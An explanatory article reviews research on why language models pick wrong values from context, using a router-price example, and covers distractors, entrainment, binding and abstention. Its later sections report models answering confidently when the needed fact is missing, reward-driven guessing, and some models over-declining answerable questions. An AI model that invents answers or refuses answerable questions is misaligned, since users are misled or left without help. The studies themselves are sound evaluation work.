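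The DySCO method raises the attention scores of selected tokens only. Before the model writes each token, it checks which parts of the context the retrieval heads are attending to, then raises the scores of those parts in every head. On the same two tests, DySCO reached 52% and 62%.

Retrieval heads often find the right text even when the model answers incorrectly. Ye and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a long list of connections between points and asked it to follow a path. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5%, but it received far less attention than before.

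DySCO is likely to help less with a hard distractor. If the retrieval heads attend to both $199 and $249, the method raises both scores by the same amount, so the ratio of their attention weights within any one head stays the same. DySCO mainly reduces attention to text that the retrieval heads had already given little weight.

### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Even a short sentence on an unrelated subject can lower the score of the right answer, although according to the formula a passage with a large margin should do almost no harm. Kukreja and colleagues put various sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin".

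| Text before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 in its logit makes "Berlin" about ten times less likely relative to any token whose logit hasn't changed. On this prompt, a sentence about computer simulations lowered the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany's capital did. The false statement is still more likely to cause an error, because it also gives the model a competing answer.

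The Germany prompt is one example, and the average effect over many facts is smaller. A short unrelated sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 on average in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.71 in Mistral-7B, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. The logits of other answers often fell too, so in Llama-3.1-8B the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. An unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens cut that lead by 1.20.

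The tests found that the sentence about computers left what the model had computed about Germany essentially unchanged. The heads that attend to answers of the right kind did not treat the sentence as one either. They gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for the right answer when the context contained it.

The team then added an unrelated sentence and searched for heads that both attended to it and contributed less to the right answer than before. They call these intrusion heads. Many are in the later layers of the model. They are mostly different from retrieval heads, although in each model between three and six heads were in the top 20 of both kinds. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the heads that earlier research had linked to contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour any token that has appeared in the context.

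The researchers split each intrusion head's output into the part that came from the added sentence and the part that came from everything else, to find out why the right answer had lost support. The added sentence made words such as "computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin", the right answer. "Berlin" lost support mainly because the words in the original prompt contributed less to it. In GPT-2 XL, an old model where the effect is large, 20 heads' direct support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of that drop came from the added sentence.

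These results only partly fit the idea of a fixed attention budget. The added sentence took between 9% and 25% of the intrusion heads' attention. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, nearly all of that came from the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information, and hardly any came from the prompt's words, so those words must also have contributed less for some other reason. Some of the loss also appeared with neutral filler of the same length, so the sentence's content doesn't explain all of it.

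### Masking the intrusion heads

If intrusion heads do harm by attending to unrelated text, blocking that attention should help. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, excluding any that also acted as retrieval heads. At the position where the model generates its next token, they blocked these heads from attending to the context. The heads' attention then moved to the remaining text, such as the question.

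The team selected the heads on simple factual prompts and used the same ones for four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant material added, HotpotQA with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and medical questions with extra research abstracts. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. Masking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only 30%.

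For comparison, the researchers ran each question without the distractors and copied the model's internal state at the final position into the run that included them. This recovered 98% of the loss, which shows that most of the damage is present at that one position and is reversible. It isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who could run the question without the distractors would already have the better answer.

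Recovery averaged 57%, but the results were uneven. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 72% to 24%, and the mask brought it back to 58%. With four extra paragraphs, accuracy fell to 40%, and the mask raised it only to 42%. In one case on the medical questions, the extra abstract had helped Pythia-6.9B, and the mask lowered its accuracy from 66% to 57%. The paper's main results give a recovery of 63% on the medical questions, but a tally in its appendix gives 45%, which would reduce the overall average to about 52%.

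It is also unclear why the mask works as well as it does. On the factual prompts, masking 17 intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised the right answer's logit by only 0.05, compared with an average loss of 1.45. Masking 14 intrusion heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the right answer's logit. These heads seem to be one part of the problem, and perhaps a small part in some models.

The four models in the main tests are base models with about 7 billion parameters, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Applying the mask also requires access to a model's internal workings, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't give customers.

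Someone must also specify which text counts as context, and the mask can't distinguish the relevant parts of that text from the irrelevant ones. When the researchers put an unrelated passage and a useful one in the same prompt, masking both made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. On the router page, the $199 and the $249 are both context, so the mask would block the chosen heads from attending to either price.

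## How a model comes to pick the wrong value

An attention head that reads the router page can pass on several prices, so the model still has to choose between $199, $249 and $89. Researchers have described three processes that can lead it to choose the wrong one. Contextual entrainment makes a number more likely as an answer merely because it appears on the page. In class-based misgeneralisation, the model identifies what sort of answer the question needs but takes the details from the wrong source. In failed binding, it fails to track which price belongs to which product, or which price is current.

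### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues found contextual entrainment by putting a short text before a question and measuring how it changed the model's next word. They built the prompts from a collection of simple facts, each with a thing, a relation and an answer, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. They might put a related fact about bananas, the irrelevant fact that Canada's capital is Ottawa, or the random word "Promotion" before a question about what colour mangoes are inside. None of these texts gives the right answer, "orange", so the model had to recall it from training.

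In all five models tested, even a random word became more likely once it had appeared in the text. Without the text, the models usually gave these words a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the text could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. If the other words' logits stay the same, that is a rise of 2.3 to 4.6 in the word's logit. But even after a hundredfold rise, a word that started at 1 in 100,000 has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so most random words remain very unlikely answers.

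An irrelevant word is more likely to mislead the model if it was already a plausible answer. Llama-3.1-8B completed "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe", and "Asia" was the second most likely answer by a wide margin. The model still answered "Europe" when the single word "Asia" came before the prompt, but it switched to "Asia" when the prompt began with "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia".

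False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit of the misleading answer rose by an average of 3.70 after true statements such as "Japan is in Asia" and by 4.72 after false ones such as "Japan is in Africa". The other four models showed the same pattern. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens whatever a word means, but that the word's meaning affects how strong the entrainment is.

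Related text also helped in one respect, because it raised the logit of the right answer as well as the wrong one. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the top completion was "Spanish". The extender's $89 may help in the same way on the router page, by showing that the answer should be an amount in dollars.

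Entrainment can't fully explain why a model would answer $249, because $199 is on the page too. If both logits rise by the same amount, the ratio between the two probabilities doesn't change. In the experiments, the context contained only the wrong answer, which gave it an advantage that $249 doesn't have. But entrainment helps explain why a wrong answer is often a number from the page. It should matter more when the page leaves out the current price, or when a wrong price appears in a form that suits the question better.

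### How entrainment differs from induction

Language models also copy text through a process called induction. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, if the text contains the meaningless string "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", the model will continue with "struction".

Suppose a shop's page has the line "Price: $249" and the model begins its answer with "Price:". Induction raises the probability of $249, because $249 followed "Price:" earlier. It doesn't raise the probability of the review count, 1,204, which followed other words. Entrainment raises the probability of both numbers, because it doesn't depend on which words came before them.

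The random words are the clearest evidence that entrainment is separate from induction. Many of the other prompts repeat a phrase, as the sentences about Iraq and Greece do, so induction could explain part of the result. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, consider induction heads especially relevant to such prompts. The two effects probably add up when the model's answer repeats the wording that came before an old price.

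### Switching off entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads responsible. They gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B a switch that could set its output to zero, and trained the switches to widen the right answer's lead over the misleading one while turning off as few heads as possible. The search selected between 30 and 110 heads (about 3% to 11%), depending on the relation.

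For countries and their capitals, it selected 36 heads. One prompt contained the false statement that Germany's capital was Moscow, followed by a request for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the second and fourth most likely next words. When the 36 heads were turned off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. The model could still do arithmetic, correct spelling and translate, and its accuracy on these tasks fell by at most 3%.

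Across all the test questions about capitals, entrainment made a misleading city in the context far more likely, raising its average rank from about 1,757 to about 38. The right answer still ranked first every time because its lead was so large, averaging 7.69. For the inside colour of fruit, the right answer's average lead was only 0.97, so errors were more likely.

Switching off the heads also raised the right answer's lead above its level with no context. For capitals, the lead was 10.76 with no context, 7.69 with the misleading text, and 13.20 with the text present but the heads off. The heads must therefore affect the choice in some way besides copying words from the context.

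Since the search picked different heads for each relation, Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Zheng and Shi have since found a large core of heads shared across relations in the same model. Across 19 relations, they put a true fact about one thing before a question about another, such as Tokyo being Japan's capital before a question about China. In about three-quarters of their test prompts, the model preferred the right answer without the added fact, and the fact cut that answer's lead over the wrong one by at least 0.5 logits. The average cut in these cases was 3.86 logits, which makes the right answer nearly 50 times less likely relative to the wrong one.

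They selected 80 heads using a mixture of relations, and 75 of these also appeared in at least one of the sets selected for a single relation. On average, the mixed set shared 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The mixed set restored the right answer's lead about as well as the specialised ones did, and it did less damage to answers when there was no misleading context. Some specialisation remains, since heads selected for one relation worked best on that relation and worst on unrelated ones. The main results also held for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

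### Entrainment in larger models

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes models much harder to mislead. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) let models answer freely instead of looking only at the next word they predicted. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the question appeared alone, after a true statement about something else, or after a false statement about its subject. For a question about which country Tokyo is in, the true statement might be "Paris is part of France" and the false one "Tokyo is part of France".

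| Model | No statement | True statement about something else | False statement about the thing asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

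The middle column measures wrong-value errors better, because a statement about Paris has no bearing on Tokyo. In that column, the tuned models lost at most about 7 points, and Mistral lost none. The last column is harder to interpret, because a model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and answers "France" is following its context, which is what a shop's assistant should do.

Liu and Chu also found that 2% to 4% of each model's heads mattered for at least half of their 16 relations. Turning these heads off cut entrainment roughly in half. Average accuracy with a misleading statement rose from 60.7% to 64.5%, still far short of the 77.5% without one. The instruction-tuned Llama recovered nearly all of its loss, rising from 77.7% to 82.2%, compared with 82.8% without the statement. In the base models, much of the lost accuracy seems to come from something other than these heads.

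How entrainment changes as models grow is less clear. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. False statements about the subject of the question raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. Random words raised it more in the largest model (1.97) than in the smallest (0.82). The Pythia models showed the same pattern.

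One proposed explanation is that larger models reason better, which helps them reject statements that conflict with what they learned in training, but are also better at copying patterns, which makes them more likely to repeat random words. If so, better reasoning would give little protection on a shop page, because a model can't have learned this morning's price in training and has nothing to check the page against.

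Liu and Chu found a different trend in newer models of up to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, the pull of true statements fell, but the pull of false ones rose slightly. The results may differ because Liu and Chu measured the probability of repeating a whole sentence. Neither team tested the leading models of 2026, whose behavior is hard to predict from the older Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models.

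### The right kind of answer from the wrong source

Irrelevant text can also mislead a model without containing the wrong answer. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, gave Llama-3-8B the words "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" and then asked for the original language of *A Secret*, a French film. The model answered "Japanese", though it answered "French" without the words about Honda.

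Their explanation is that the model combined the kind of answer the question needed, a language, with the fact that Honda is from Japan, and so answered "Japanese". They call this class-based misgeneralisation, where the class is the kind of answer needed. The model was right to answer with a language, but it chose the one associated with the car company instead of the film.

To see how often irrelevant context changes a model's answer, researchers combined 27,600 factual questions with 3,900 unrelated statements each, for a total of about 106 million prompts. Accuracy fell only modestly, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3-8B, but the added statement changed 38.3% of that model's answers. Many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, and some corrected an error.

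The researchers then manually checked 500 answers that the added statement seemed to have introduced. Each was among the model's top three choices with the statement but outside the top ten without it. Of these, 84.4% were the right kind of answer, 81.6% reflected some feature of the statement, and 71.0% met both criteria. The last figure describes only this group of answers, so it doesn't apply to the model's errors in general.

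### What happens inside the model

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two steps inside the model. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert its intermediate state after each layer into scores for possible next words. In one prompt about a film's language, the highest-scoring word was "languages" around the middle of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the end. Averages over many prompts showed the same progression from the kind of answer to a specific one.

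In a second experiment, the researchers added noise to the model's representation of either the statement or the question, then restored parts of the undamaged version to see which parts brought the answer back. Information from the question and information from the unrelated statement reached the final position along different routes, and both routes were active whichever answer the model gave. The competition took place mostly between layers 17 and 24.

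The team took 1,000 prompts in which the unrelated statement had determined the answer and stopped the final position from attending to that statement in layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The average probability of the misleading answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, compared with 21.0% when the team blocked two randomly chosen layers. This is good evidence that attention to the statement in layers 17 and 24 contributes to the error, though more than half of the answers stayed the same.

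The larger Llama-3-70B was nearly as susceptible. An answer introduced by the unrelated statement ranked first in about 24% of its prompts, compared with 25% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Both are base models completing odd pairs of sentences, so these figures don't show how often a current assistant would make this mistake.

### Why a wrong price should be likelier than a version number

Cheng and colleagues note a simpler case, in which the model copies a word of the right kind from the context. After a statement that someone's mother tongue is French, the model gave "French" as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. They report a high rate of such copying but give no figure.

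If prices work the same way, a question about the router's price first makes the model favour amounts of money, which include $249 and $89 but not the firmware version or the review count. The model should therefore return another price more often than it returns $2.49 or $1,204. Entrainment alone would give no reason to expect this difference, because it raises the probability of every number on the page.

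Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't confirm this inference, because they allowed only answers that began with a capital letter, which ruled out numbers. There is also some evidence against it. In the materials science papers that Ning and colleagues studied, extraction tools returned values of the wrong property much more often than they swapped values between materials. That may be because the papers contained many such values, but the tools clearly didn't reject every number of the wrong kind.

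The protection also depends on whether the model can identify what each number is. The label in "Firmware 2.49" shows that the number is not a price. If a converter has moved the label several lines away, 2.49 looks much like a price because it has two digits after the decimal point. A version number such as 4.1.7 would be less likely to be mistaken for one.

Class-based misgeneralisation may also produce some invented prices. The $179 that appears nowhere on the router page could be a typical price for a router of last year's type, which the model gave because it had read a mention of the older model. This would be similar to answering "Japanese" after reading about Honda, but the experiments on languages and places don't show that it happens with prices.

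### How models link values to products

Once the model has narrowed the choice to prices, it must match each price to its product. The link between a value and the item it describes is called binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short texts, in one of which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France.

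They found that the model marks the two halves of each pair with matching tags. A tag is a list of numbers that the model adds to its internal representation of a word. For the router page, this would mean

representation of "$199" = content of "$199" + tag for pair 1

representation of "$89" = content of "$89" + tag for pair 2

The word "router" would also carry the tag for pair 1, and "extender" the tag for pair 2. To find the router's price, the model searches for the value with the same tag as "router".

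Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the tags inside a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, without changing the text. Before the exchange, accuracy on the two people was 99% and 100%. Exchanging the two countries' tags reduced it to 0% and 3%, because the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. When the researchers also exchanged the people's tags, the pairs matched again and accuracy rose to 97% and 99%. Adding random numbers in place of the tags had almost no effect.

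The same swap on the router page would make the model answer $89, even though it had read every word correctly. The experiment shows that faulty tags are enough to cause such an error, but it doesn't show that they cause the errors people see in practice. Feng and Steinhardt also found that models have more trouble telling apart tags that are numerically close, which suggests one way binding could fail without anyone altering the tags.

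### Finding a price in a long list

Two people and two countries are easy to keep apart, but a page comparing twenty routers is harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of retrieving a bound value:

- The positional mechanism finds the pair by its place in the list, such as the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, so "Ann" leads to whatever the text links to Ann.
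- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word itself.

These normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers gave the model two versions of a list. Just before the model retrieved the answer, they copied its internal state at the last word of one prompt into the other.

| Pair | List that received the state | List that supplied the state |
|---|---|---|
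| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The copied state came from a question about Ann, and the answer was "pie", from the second pair. In the list that received the state, position leads to "jam", the second item, while Ann's name leads to "ale" and the direct pointer leads to "pie". The model's answer therefore shows which mechanism had the most influence.

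With lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end but poorly in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, so the positional signal seems to become blurred. The other two mechanisms are more precise and usually make up for this.

The researchers summarised the combined effect in a formula. The score of item *i* in the list is

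score(*i*) = positional weight × bell curve centred on the expected position + lexical weight, if *i* is the item linked to the name + reflexive weight, if the pointer leads to *i*

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, which spreads the positional signal over neighbouring items. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, while a version that used only an exact position scored 0.44. The same broad pattern appeared in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters.

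Adding harmless filler between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal was also nearly useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. A long comparison page has both problems, with many products and a lot of text between their prices. The formula suggests that a model that gets a price wrong there will often give the price of a nearby product. This too is an inference, because the experiments used foods, boxes and similar items rather than prices.

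A model that binds each price to the right product can still give the old price. "Home router" leads to both $249 and $199, because both belong to the router. The model must also link each amount to its status as old or current, and it may have no basis for doing so if the page has lost its strikethrough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results don't cover this case, because no item in their lists had two partners of the same kind.

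### Old values that interfere with new ones

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested what happens when the same item has many values in succession. For example, a patient's blood pressure might be recorded as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. The last reading is the latest, but the two earlier ones have the same label and look just as plausible. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for the way earlier memories disrupt the recall of newer ones.

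Wang and Sun gave models a long stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", with the categories mixed together. Each category received between 3 and 400 values, all ordinary words. The models then had to report the last value for every category. The instructions came before the stream and the question after it, so the task was stated before the updates began.

Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Medium and large models began with perfect scores, but at 400 updates nearly all of the medium ones had fallen to zero, while the large ones still did relatively well. Across 30 models, size predicted resistance to interference, but maximum context length did not.

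Most errors were old values of the right category. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the latest one. With more updates, the models returned much older values. When accuracy had nearly collapsed, they often gave one of the first values in the stream or a word that had never been in it. In the router example, the wrong answers would at first be the previous price, then much older prices, and eventually invented ones like $179.

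Longer streams contain more text as well as more old values, so Wang and Sun ran another test that kept the text's length constant. They updated all 46 categories but asked about only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when it had to report two values and less than 5% when it had to report all 46, so text length alone can't explain the difference. The old values may not fully explain it either, because reporting more values also requires a longer answer. Reporting one product's price is a much easier task than reporting all 46 values.

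Telling the models to forget earlier updates helped little, improving accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates per category. Many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction, so the instruction seems to have steered the models towards values it was meant to dismiss. Step-by-step reasoning made no difference or made things worse in three of the four pairs of models compared.

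The researchers got better results by inserting a made-up question about the values so far and a made-up reply, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it had on 30 to 45 without one. The break works by making the model disregard everything that precedes it, so the method would be risky on a shop page, where the current price might appear before the break.

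All of these tests ended in May 2025, and current models would probably score higher. Even in those tests, the larger models made no errors with three values per category, so one superseded price should cause little interference by itself. The greater difficulty is that the router page has no rule for choosing between $249 and $199. Wang and Sun told the models that the last value was the current one. That rule would happen to give the right answer here because $199 comes second, but it would give the wrong answer, $249, on a page that puts the list price after the sale price.

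## What models do when the target value is missing

Suppose the router page still labels $249 as the list price and advertises the extender at $89, but the current price of $199 has failed to load. If someone asks what the router costs now, the model should reply that the current price isn't on the page. Researchers call this abstention, which means declining to answer because the context doesn't contain the answer.

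Abstaining is a different task from choosing between prices. If the page includes $199, a model only has to score it above $249. Without $199, $249 is the best match left, and a model that only compares prices will return it. To abstain, the model has to judge that even the best match doesn't answer the question and write something like "Not stated", which it can't copy from the page.

Suppose a model's logits for the first token of its answer are 5 for "$199", 3 for "$249", 2 for "Not" and 1 for "$89". The model then has an 83% chance of giving $199 and a 13% chance of giving one of the wrong prices. If we delete $199 and leave the other logits alone, the chance of a wrong price rises to 76%, and "Not" gets the remaining 24%. A good model would also raise the logit of "Not" when it finds no current price, so the risk of a wrong price in practice depends on how reliably models do that.

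### The distracting effect of a passage

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, used abstention to measure how distracting a passage is. They give a model a question q and one passage p that doesn't answer it, and tell the model to write NO-RESPONSE if the documents contain no answer. The distracting effect is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the model abstains. To compute it, they put NO-RESPONSE at the end of the prompt and read off the probability that the model gave to its first token, so the model never has to write an answer. If "Not" plays the part of NO-RESPONSE in the example above, the router page has a distracting effect of 0.76.

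The score doesn't show what the model would have answered, or whether the answer would have come from the passage or from memory. The researchers therefore use it mainly to rank passages for the same question. Most passages scored high with Falcon-3-3B, a small model, because it often didn't follow the instruction to abstain.

The table compares passages from a Wikipedia search with passages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote on request, and shows how often each kind was the most distracting for Llama-3.1-8B. The shares add up to more than 100% because they include ties. The router examples are invented.

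| Kind of passage | Router example | Most distracting |
|---|---|---|
| Top search result without the answer, after reranking | A page about last year's router | 52.0% |
| Top search result without the answer | A page about last year's router | 41.3% |
| Wrong answer, denied | "It is a myth that the router costs $229." | 27.2% |
| Wrong answer, uncertain | "The router may cost $229." | 24.3% |
| Wrong answer, hypothetical | "Without import taxes, the router would cost $229." | 18.8% |
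| Related topic | "The extender costs $89." | 12.4% |

In reranking, a second model reorders the search results by relevance. This usually improves a search, but here it made the top passages without an answer more distracting. A passage that both the search and the reranker rank highly is likely to look relevant to the language model too.

Of the written passages, those on a related topic distracted the model least. The other three kinds give a wrong answer to the question, though they mark it as false, uncertain or imaginary. If prices work the same way, a model should wrongly answer $249 more often than $89, and the words "list price" may do less to prevent that error than one would hope.

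Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, since the seven models they tested ranked passages similarly. The correlations between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, which seems too low to support that claim. One passage about the film that featured Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

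Adding a high-scoring passage also lowered accuracy when the gold passage with the answer was present, by 6 to 11 points depending on the model. Some of the wrong answers were irrelevant dates. When asked when the first airbag went into a car, Qwen-2.5-3B answered August 5, 1952, the date of a patent application, although the gold passage gave the right answer, the 1970s.

The team then trained two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. In half the examples, one passage was relevant and four were highly distracting, and in the other half, all five were distracting. When the passages lacked the answer, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on test questions from the same source rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When the passages contained the answer, its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 59.8%, slightly less than the 62.4% it reached after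 training on ordinary search results.

This training doesn't teach the model to abstain. The target was always the correct answer, even when no passage contained it, so the model learned to disregard the passages and rely on what it had memorized. That works for trivia questions, but the model can't have memorized a router's current price, and training it to answer anyway could make it more likely to give a wrong one.

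### When a context is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked whether RAG systems fail because the model misuses its documents or because the documents don't contain the answer. They call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer exists given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right sort, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The answer doesn't have to be true, so yesterday's copy of the router page is sufficient even if the price changed this morning.

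A context with several possible answers is sufficient only if it also shows how to tell them apart. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about taking the train to Marseille does. By this standard, a flattened page with $249 and $199 on consecutive lines and no labels is insufficient, even though it contains the right price. If only an unlabelled $249 remains beside the router's name, the page is arguably sufficient, and $249 is a reasonable answer.

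The team labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then tested whether software could do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to break each question into smaller ones first, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. A simple search for the known right answer in the context agreed 81% of the time, but a shop's assistant couldn't use this method because it doesn't know the right answer in advance.

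Five models then answered the 115 questions. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
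| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors when the answer was present and nearly the most when it was missing. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Models also abstain less when they are given documents. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the documents often contain the answer.

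Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the paper's contributors, report in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The higher rate covers only questions whose documents lacked the information needed to answer them, and these may be harder than the full set of questions behind the 10.2%.

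On standard question sets, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and many had answers it remembered from training. Neither guessing nor memory helps a model give today's price at a particular shop.

### Taking the answer out of a passage

Ming and colleagues used a fairer test, which keeps the question and removes only the answer. For 2,400 questions from ten existing collections, they had a language model rewrite the passage so that it no longer supported the answer, while leaving or adding related paragraphs. They told the models they were testing to reply "unknown" if the context had no answer.

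One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009. The rewritten passage gives both percentages, but only for 2015. A model that answers "carpooling" makes the same mistake as one that gives $249 as the current price. Both answers rely on figures that measure the right quantity but come from the wrong time.

All 18 models did worse on the altered passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium scored 75.8% on the originals, close to the best model, but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the altered passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 71.8%.

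*When Confidence Fails* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and adds "insufficient information" as an option. This is even closer to deleting $199 from a list of prices. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" more often than the other models did, in 38.2% of cases. The models usually picked one of the remaining original options, often with high confidence.

All of these results come from models from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They asked each of 3,344 questions twice, once with the key fact in the context and once without it. They measured two errors: over-answering, where a model answers although the fact is missing, and over-abstention, where it declines although the fact is there. They tested 27 open models and ran 12 of them both with and without a thinking mode, in which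 the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Answered without the fact | Declined with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Gemma has improved between generations, though it still answers nearly a quarter of the questions it should decline. Most of the models lean towards answering, but the two Olmo models lean towards declining, and the smaller one declines almost half of the questions it could have answered.

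Thinking mode made over-answering worse in nearly every Qwen model, with Qwen3.5-9B as the main exception. Zhang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning with thinking on and off, so their comparison isolates the effect of the mode itself. This differs from the comparison by Ming and colleagues, whose result theirs seems to contradict. Zhang and colleagues suggest that over-answering comes partly from how recent models are trained. That training rewards correct answers and often treats an appropriate "I don't know" as a failure, so guessing often carries no extra penalty.

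Some of the over-answers were correct because the model remembered the missing fact. Zhang and colleagues still count these as errors, since they instructed the models to use only the context. In most model families, larger models answered from memory more often. The rates in the table therefore overstate how often a model would give a wrong price, since it could rarely recall the correct one.

These are not leading closed models, for which the evidence is mixed. The three leading models in Li's tests correctly declined to give the pump's maximum pressure when the extractor had dropped it, but the assistants in BeSeenByAI's test usually named a price for companies whose websites showed none. The assistants could find many more prices because they could search the web, while Li's models had a single document.

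### Telling a model not to make things up

An obvious remedy is to instruct the model to say when the answer is missing. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested this instruction on four low-cost models from 2025. They condensed Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, which is about 2 million tokens long, to various lengths and inserted invented facts about its characters that no model could know from training.

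The questions separately measured whether a model could repeat a fact from the text (extraction), draw a conclusion from such facts (inference), and avoid inventing an answer when the text had none (faithfulness). The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text supports. The other version also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was missing and not to assume anything, and it ended with "Don't make it up."

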